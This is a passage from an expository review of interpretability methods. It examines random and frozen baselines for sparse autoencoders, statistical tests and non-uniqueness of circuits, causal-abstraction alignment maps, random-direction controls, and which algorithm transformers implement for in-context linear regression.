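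High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because the noise control's latents had high entropy too. They were active on many unrelated tokens, and nobody could describe them well. The trained network differed in having some latents with both high entropy and good descriptions. In random networks, the descriptions got worse as entropy rose. A researcher who claims that an SAE has found abstract concepts should therefore compare how many latents score highly on both measures in the trained network and in the baselines. This test of abstraction is still imperfect, since a latent that responds to ten spellings of one word would pass it.

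The explanation method may also have contributed to the overlap. A forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results as valid but thought they were partly due to the explanation pipeline. The report is second-hand, but it fits the entropy results, since a method that rewarded abstract descriptions more would probably have favoured the trained network.

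### Why earlier comparisons came out differently

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Heap and colleagues say this is consistent with their results for small models. They suggest that scores rise with model size because larger models get larger SAEs, in which each latent can be more specific. A latent that responds to one token is easy to describe, and an SAE trained on a random network can have many such latents.

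In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that model board games and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that language differs from chess because a latent can look meaningful merely by detecting a rare word with its own meaning, such as "serendipitous". Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces), need not be rare or correspond to single tokens.

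What counted as success probably mattered too. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with known facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a certain square. A game record lists moves, so a network often has to combine many of them to work out where the pieces are. An automated explanation, however, can describe any regularity in a latent's activity, including a preference for one word. The two results are therefore compatible, and a test against facts the network must compute is better evidence of learning.

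### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

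| SAE type | Recovered when all directions are equally common | Recovered when some are far more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents, so that the first few can reconstruct the data roughly on their own.

When the directions were equally common, the three unsuccessful types of SAE still explained about 67% of the variance. This is the clearest result, because these SAEs had the right number of latents and the data came from the kind of process SAEs assume.

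The second column is less surprising than it looks because a small share of the directions accounts for most of the activity. The probability that a direction was active ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 7% of directions account for about half of all activity and the most common 9% for about 59%. An SAE that finds only these can reconstruct much of the data. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered around five times as many directions as the others, so you could not tell from explained variance which type had recovered the most.

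The problem also occurs in more complex data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose known features are correlated and hierarchical. When Korznikov and colleagues used it, a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE with more active latents both explained about 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

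### Freezing part of the SAE

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions start at random and can move, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

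They reported that these baselines match trained SAEs in automated explanation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores do not all come from the same baseline. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder and the editing score to the soft-frozen one. The results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs, were:

| | Gemma-2-2B: explained variance | Probing | Editing | Llama-3-8B: explained variance | Probing | Editing |
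|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The strictly frozen versions reconstruct activations much less accurately than trained SAEs. The same gap appears in JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma, where explained variance is 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.61 with a frozen encoder, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. On Gemma, the strictly frozen versions are also clearly worse at editing.

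The frozen decoder's probing score of 0.692 is weak evidence against the trained SAE. Probes and automated explanations use only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines, and here the encoder had about 170 million trainable weights. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for both scores, and it did worse. Its probing score on Gemma was 0.638, and only about 30% of its latents had an explanation score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

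Even so, 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A researcher who reports a sparse probing score should therefore compare it with the score of the best latent from a random encoder of the same size.

### How random the soft-frozen baseline is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to a trained SAE overall, with an average explanation score of 0.88. But its directions can learn a great deal. Let r be a latent's starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

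w = 0.8r + 0.6u.

This vector also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine is 0.8 with r, which is within the limit, and 0.6 with u.

Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Almost any concept's direction is therefore nearly at right angles to almost every starting direction, and any latent can move until its cosine with the concept's direction is about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the limit of any starting direction. This rules out learning the concept's exact direction, but a cosine of 0.6 may be close enough for many tests.

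They also tried stricter limits, which show how much this freedom matters. The last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with a direction at right angles to the start | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
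| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance improves as the directions are allowed to move further. Editing improves too, but most of the gain comes from the first small movement, and loosening the limit past 0.90 adds little. Probing performance barely changes among the restricted SAEs. The soft-frozen result therefore supports the conclusion that an SAE can edit facts well without finding exact directions, but not the stronger conclusion that random directions edit facts just as well.

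Korznikov and colleagues based the limit of 0.8 on how a JumpReLU SAE behaved early in training. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions were still close to where they had started. They suggest that SAEs may be "lazy", improving their scores through small adjustments to random directions. But measurements from the first tenth of training cannot show where the directions end up.

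### Scores that are too noisy or too narrow

Some of the matches reflect weak tests. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) computed standard SAE scores five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For probing with a single latent, he estimated that two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect a difference of 0.004, so the comparison is worth repeating with it.

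With only three training runs, the editing comparison is also very uncertain. On Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.008 higher than the trained SAE, but the spread between runs gives a 90% interval from about 0.07 lower to 0.09 higher. The result would fail an equivalence test with any margin below 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each metric and found trained SAEs significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With so few runs, the non-significant results do not show that the trained and baseline SAEs performed equally well.

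On Llama, the editing score also barely separates a collapsed SAE from a trained one. An edit that changes nothing fails to alter the target fact but leaves every other fact alone, so it should score about 0.5. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder collapsed during training and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. That gap of about 0.04 left the baselines little room to do worse. Scores at a later layer of Gemma fell in a similarly narrow range, between 0.49 and 0.51.

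### What an uninformative score leaves open

If a random baseline can match an SAE's score, the score does not show that the SAE has learned anything, but, as with the neutral model of the Panamanian forest, the match does not show that it has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture information from trained networks that random networks lack, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

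Korznikov and colleagues sometimes conflate these conclusions. TopK recovered the artificial directions best, but on Gemma its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. They infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. But we cannot conclude that TopK failed to find the right directions in Gemma if the scores do not indicate whether an SAE has found them.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and found that those with more accurate directions usually did better at sparse probing. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAEs had room to learn, depending on the task and the number of latents. Sparse probing can therefore help compare very different SAEs, even though a good score does not prove that any particular latent is correct.

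### Testing whether latents recur

Later work in 2026 looked for statistics that separate learned latents from random ones more clearly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data but different random starts. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in almost none.

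They then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its latents could still get high automated explanation scores, but very few recurred reliably. Of the two measures, only recurrence distinguished the random network from the trained one.

This result is also evidence against lazy training, at least for these SAEs. Suppose two latents with unrelated random starts both move towards the same concept as far as the soft-frozen limit allows. Each reaches a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, but their cosine with each other is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Most latents recur at a cosine of 0.7, so they must have moved further from their random starts than the soft-frozen baseline permits.

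Latents that do not recur may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. In our two-dimensional example, one SAE might describe activations with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with two different directions in the same plane. Both could reconstruct the activations, so the data would identify the plane but not the individual latents.

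In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) asked whether recurring latents also have the same effect on a network. He trained several SAEs on each of three layers from image networks and paired each latent with its closest counterpart in another SAE. He then removed each latent's contribution and recorded how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

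| Layer | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (smaller SAE) | 70% |
| Any of the three, paired with a frozen random decoder | 0% |

At the layer where the removal takes place, two latents need a cosine of at least 0.87 to agree this closely, and a random direction in hundreds of dimensions almost never comes near that, so the zero is unsurprising. The pass rates for trained pairs are more informative, because independently trained SAEs could reach them only by converging on similar directions and activity. These rates also vary greatly by layer. At layer 6 of DINOv2, most latents had no counterpart with the same effect, so a researcher should not treat a latent from a single SAE there as a basic unit of the network.

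*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that recurrence does not establish what a latent means. A latent that responds only to "trainers" might recur in every SAE. The comparison with a fully random GPT-2 also does not show which part of training makes latents recur, since trained embeddings alone might be enough. Running the same test on a network with trained embeddings and random later layers would help determine whether they are.

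## Random baselines for circuits and interventions

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They find circuits by intervening, which means changing one internal part at a time and watching the output. Interventions give stronger evidence than probes because they can show that the network uses a part. They still need a baseline, since removing almost any large group of parts will make a network worse at a task.

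### Finding and scoring a circuit

A much-studied example is the prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", which a good language model completes with "Mary". Researchers score the model by how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". They usually consider attention heads, which move information between words; MLP blocks, which process each word separately; and the connections between them.

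The standard method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and record its score.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, such as one with different names, and save the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Take the change in the score as a measure of the component's importance.

Repeating this for every connection is slow, so many researchers estimate the change from gradients. Suppose the score is a², where the activation a is 3 for the original sentence and 1 for the corrupted one. The true change in the score is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the change in a gives an estimate of 6 × (−2) = −12. The average gradient between 3 and 1 is 4, which gives the correct change, 4 × (−2) = −8. EAP-IG, a popular method, uses averages of this kind, although in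 a real network they are only approximate.

The most important connections form the proposed circuit. Researchers test whether it is sufficient by patching every connection outside it, and whether it is necessary by patching only the connections inside it. Suppose the full network scores "Mary" 4 points above the alternative, and scores the two equally when every connection carries corrupted values. If the gap is 3.4 points when only the circuit is left unpatched, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 85%.

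### Five tests from 2024

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each outscore the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** after someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the original network's scores.
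- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much irrelevant connections matter, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its connections.

The other two compare the circuit with random circuits:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit should reproduce the network's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits do.
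- **Partial necessity:** removing the circuit should do more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits.

A few connections chosen at random would rarely link the input to the output, so Shi and colleagues built each random circuit from complete paths. They made each path by following random connections from the input until they reached the output, and they added paths until the circuit had the required size. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, a proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show that it beats more than 90% of all such circuits.

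They tested six circuits. Two came from networks whose weights other researchers had set with a hand-designed program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained networks. Their tasks were completing a repeated sequence (induction), naming the next variable in a description of Python code (docstring), the "Mary" task, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73 (greater-than).

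| Test | Programmed circuits | Induction | Docstring | "Mary" task | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Both pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Both pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from outside the proposed one | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole network | – | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

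The failures on equivalence are less serious than they look, because the test measures how often the circuit scores lower but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower on every sentence would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the ideal tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes unless there is evidence against it, so testing fewer sentences makes passing easier. The equivalence test for probes described earlier instead requires evidence that a difference is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a bad circuit.

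All four trained circuits did well on sufficiency. The "Mary" and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. But even a random circuit that large can easily omit a connection the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular connections, a random circuit that includes each with probability 0.9 will include all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The result therefore shows that the proposed circuits contain connections the task needs, but not that they contain only those. In fact, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and 20% of the "Mary" circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

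In the tests of necessity for these two tasks, patching the entire network did less damage than patching the circuit alone. The anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted sentence. It may have arisen because patching everything gives the network a consistent set of activations from another sentence, while patching a part mixes activations from two sentences. Whatever the reason, the damage depends on what replaces the original activations, so a random circuit is a fair baseline only if the researcher patches it in the same way as the circuit being tested.

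### Circuits from other tasks as a baseline

Researchers still compare circuits with random ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models represent whether something is alive. When its circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they were 86 to 94 percentage points ahead of random connections, which therefore had faithfulness close to zero. By contrast, *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a circuit that scored 0.25 there would be only about 0.05 to 0.15 above random.

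A circuit can easily beat a random set of components without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits with random sets that had the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks, across six tasks and five models. Matching the number of each type matters because MLP blocks made up only about 4% of the components in one model but as much as 41% of a circuit, so a random set chosen without regard to type would contain far fewer of them. Removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing a matched random set, although the difference was small for a Boolean logic task.

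They then removed the circuits for other tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. The circuits shared many components, mostly MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything. Random parts are therefore a suitable baseline for the claim that a circuit matters, but other tasks' circuits are a better baseline for the claim that it performs this task in particular.

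Circuits built from smaller units had the opposite problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. These shared neurons would therefore form a circuit that was specific to the task but described few of the steps in any one example.

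Newer benchmarks mainly compare methods of finding circuits. *MIB* (2025) introduced a standard one, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, and the organisers measure the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This prevents entrants from reporting only their most favourable size, but high faithfulness at every size would not show that a circuit is specific or unique.

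### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, in which every neuron acted as a simple logical operation, such as "A and B". That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with nine neurons, including its inputs and output.

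They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its steps. They tried two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to match them to neurons, with at least one perfect match for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks with none.

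These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In another XOR network, two of the matching algorithms were "at least one input, but not both" and "not (both or neither)". In the first, one neuron represented "at least one" and another represented "not both". In the second, the same neurons represented "neither" and "both", so it described the same computation with the meanings of high and low activations reversed. Many of the perfect circuits may also differ only by a connection that does nothing. The search still ruled out most candidate algorithms, since only 4 of 56 fitted this network.

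The problem remains after allowing for this, because "at least one" also matched either of two different neurons. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, so these tests cannot identify a unique one.

In a minor part of this study, reported in an appendix, Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as an example of misleading explanations of random networks. The example is weak because a random network that computes "A or B" does so by some sequence of steps, which a circuit may describe correctly. The finding shows that a good circuit need not result from training, but it does not show that the circuit is false.

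Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the search and see whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with three tasks and three language models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 14 in common, score 14/26, or 0.54.

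When they redrew the example sentences at random from the same data, the average index was 0.56. That is below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but far above chance. In a network with 10,000 connections, two random circuits of 20 connections will share an average of 20 × 20/10,000 = 0.04 connections, so their index will almost always be zero. The searches thus find something repeatable, even though many of the connections are unreliable.

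Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, six of seven settings found circuits that disagreed with the full network on 19% or 20% of examples. The overlap between these circuits and the most typical one ranged from 0.09 to 1, so circuits that performed almost equally well were not always similar. On the "Mary" task, overlaps were as low as 0.07, but those circuits disagreed with the network on at least 69% of examples, so the differences between them are weak evidence about whether good circuits are unique.

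Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Some of the variation may come from small samples or inaccurate gradient estimates, which researchers could reduce. A unique circuit could exist even if current methods do not reliably find it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different circuits carry out different computations. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task that used common words in some examples and rare words in others. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but that alone doesn't show that there were two mechanisms. Connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

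This null result is more convincing than most because Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could have found a difference. They trained small networks to follow two rules and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The tests separated the two mechanisms. On the copying task, they had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The results are therefore evidence against all but small differences between the circuits. The computations could still differ in ways the circuits do not represent, such as the features inside a component.

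### Matching a random network to an algorithm

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does. It might compute whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compare the two results. An interchange intervention tests for one of these steps. The researcher runs the network on an input in which both pairs match, but replaces the activations thought to hold the left pair's result with those from an input whose left pair does not match. If the network uses this algorithm and those activations do hold that result, the output should change from yes to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output expected from the algorithm.

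The left answer may be spread over many activations. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert the activations into a new list of numbers, make the swap there, and convert the result back. They train the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require the map to be linear.

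Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible output.
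4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how the map can succeed. Since different inputs produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself. After the swap, it can look up the algorithm's answer and return activations that make the network output it. The map has then performed the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

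Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem does not cover random networks that fail the task. The evidence about random networks comes from experiments, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the theorem as if it covered them. On the task with two pairs, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with a small random network, where guessing would give about 50%. On the "Mary" task, a flexible map was almost perfect for random Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. For the two smallest sizes, it did worse on the trained model than on the random one.

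The largest model began to learn the "Mary" task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps did well only later in training, roughly as the model's own performance improved. This supports the usual reply, which is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues accept this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they see no general way to decide how complicated a map should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained language model was then known to store such information non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods, so a strict limit on the map might hide real structure.

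A linear map doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a step of the algorithm. In one test, a map more flexible than a rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

One useful check is to train a new map of the same type on random networks. If a flexible map does nearly as well on them as on the trained network, its accuracy is weak evidence about mechanism, as with a probe that has low selectivity. A second check is to test the map on data it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general step of the algorithm.

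### Choosing a random direction

Researchers also use random directions to judge the effect of changing an activation. In 2024 Wes Gurnee used this baseline to argue that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Replacing activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction changed the network's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction.

His random directions were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and changes in those directions may affect the output more. Each layer of the small GPT-2 model has 768 activations per token. Suppose the output depends on only ten directions, which account for half of the variation in real activations. An isotropic change has on average 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length in those ten directions. A change of the same length that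 varies as real activations do has 50%, so it moves the activations about √(0.50/0.013), or 6.2, times as far in those directions. An SAE's error could therefore look unusually harmful just because it resembles ordinary variation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with directions matched to real activations. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance (how much each activation varies and which ones vary together) as real ones, and used the difference between two of these random activations as a direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text.

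An earlier baseline by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), also matched the covariance, but it moved from the original activation x towards a random one, r. Moving a fifth of the way gives 0.8x + 0.2r, which removes 20% of x as well as adding 20% of r. An SAE error need not remove any of x, so the comparison was unfair. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that directions that subtracted part of x had a larger effect than those that did not.

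Most of the apparent excess harm from SAE errors disappeared with the new baselines. Averaged over about two million tokens, SAE errors still changed GPT-2's predictions far more than isotropic changes did, but changes in the matched directions generally had effects much closer to those of SAE errors. In layer 6, matched changes and SAE errors had nearly the same effect. The results varied considerably between layers, so SAE errors could still be unusually harmful in some of them.

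The new baseline also weakened a claim in favour of SAEs, that the directions of their latents are especially important to the network. The evidence was that moving along these directions had more effect than moving in isotropic directions. Some SAE directions had more effect than matched directions and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents were active at once.

The isotropic comparison is valid evidence that SAE errors affect predictions more than changes in arbitrary directions, which matters to someone who wants to replace activations with reconstructions. The matched comparison instead tests whether the errors do more damage than ordinary variation of the same size, and so whether they need a special explanation. Even if they do no more damage, the errors may still have structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function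 of the original activations can predict about half of the error, which would be impossible if the error were pure noise.

A baseline that matches the covariance of real activations can still miss their other properties. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE latents with realistic statistics. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on GPT-2's output, but the artificial ones lacked this stability. A claim that depends on this stability would need a baseline that preserves it, such as moving from one real activation towards another.

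## Inferring a network's algorithm from behaviour that matches a simulated one

A network whose outputs match those of a known algorithm may not be running that algorithm, because a different one could produce the same outputs. For example, a calculator that returns 12 for 3 × 4 might have multiplied, or it might have added 3 four times.

### Learning a rule from a prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt, even though their weights do not change while they read it. To find out how, researchers study a simple version in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt gives examples that pair a list of numbers, x, with a weighted sum of those numbers, y. The coefficients in the sum, w, are hidden and differ from prompt to prompt. The network has to predict y for a new x.

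This is a linear regression problem, and statisticians have several ways to solve it:

- Least squares chooses the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls them towards zero.
- Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest.
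- Newton-type methods also use how quickly that slope changes, and usually need far fewer steps.
- Bayesian averaging considers every possible w and averages their predictions according to how probable each w is, given the examples.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on prompts with 40 examples of eight numbers each and measured the average squared difference between the transformers' predictions and those of several standard methods. Least squares matched the transformers' predictions closely, with a scaled difference below 0.01, while nearest-neighbour methods and a single step of gradient descent matched them less closely.

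When they added noise to the answers, the best match was ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the hidden weights. The ridge estimate is also the Bayesian average in this setting. For example, suppose a prompt has one example, x = 1 and y = 3, and both variances are 1. Least squares gives a weight of 3, and ridge regression shrinks this to 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5 because some of the 3 is probably noise.

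These matches are little evidence of the steps inside the network. The network is trained to minimize squared error, and the Bayesian average has the smallest possible expected squared error, so any network that learned the task well would match it, however it did the calculation. Without noise, matching least squares is equally uninformative, because gradient descent and Newton's method both reach the least-squares answer if run long enough.

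Shallower networks made larger errors, which could have revealed more about how they worked. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent. But Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the one-layer match was poor in absolute terms, so gradient descent was only the best of the candidates they tried.

Also in 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers learn from prompts by gradient descent, with each layer performing one step. They showed that suitable weights exist. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows the same for ridge regression and least squares. These proofs establish that a transformer could run an algorithm, but not that training produces a transformer that runs it.

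### A prompt on which two algorithms disagree

Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and 3 and the new x is (1, 1), so the right answer is 5. With a step size of 1, gradient descent calculates the error on each example, multiplies it by that example's x, and adds the results to the weights.

Prompt A gives the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3. The first errors are 2 and 3, so the weights become exactly 2 and 3 after one step. Prompt B gives (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 0.1) → 0.3. The first weight again reaches 2 in one step, but the second rises by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Each step closes just 1% of the second weight's remaining gap to 3.

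Newton's method can start from the same point, with 99% of the gap left, but each iteration squares the remaining fraction. After ten iterations, that fraction is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.00003.

| Method | Prediction on prompt A | Prediction on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | 5.00 | 2.29 |
| Newton's method, 10 iterations | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Of the two prompts, only prompt B can distinguish the methods. It is ill-conditioned, meaning that its inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. Even on prompt B, gradient descent would make the same prediction as ten Newton iterations if it ran for 1,024 steps, so to rule out gradient descent, a researcher also needs to know how many steps the network can perform.

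In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a new output step for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to get a prediction from every layer. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient-descent steps whose errors best matched the layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient-descent steps grew exponentially, with some single layers adding hundreds. On ill-conditioned data, the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps.

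This is strong evidence against one step of ordinary gradient descent per layer, which would need far more than 12 layers. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, because BFGS, which improves at a similar rate, also matched the layers' progress. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some method of this family. They also proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. That design would allow only four iterations in 12 layers, so a network that matches 21 must use a different one. The ill-conditioned test is limited because the network in it was also trained on ill-conditioned data, and may have learned a different algorithm from the network that saw only easy prompts.

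### The position in 2025 and 2026

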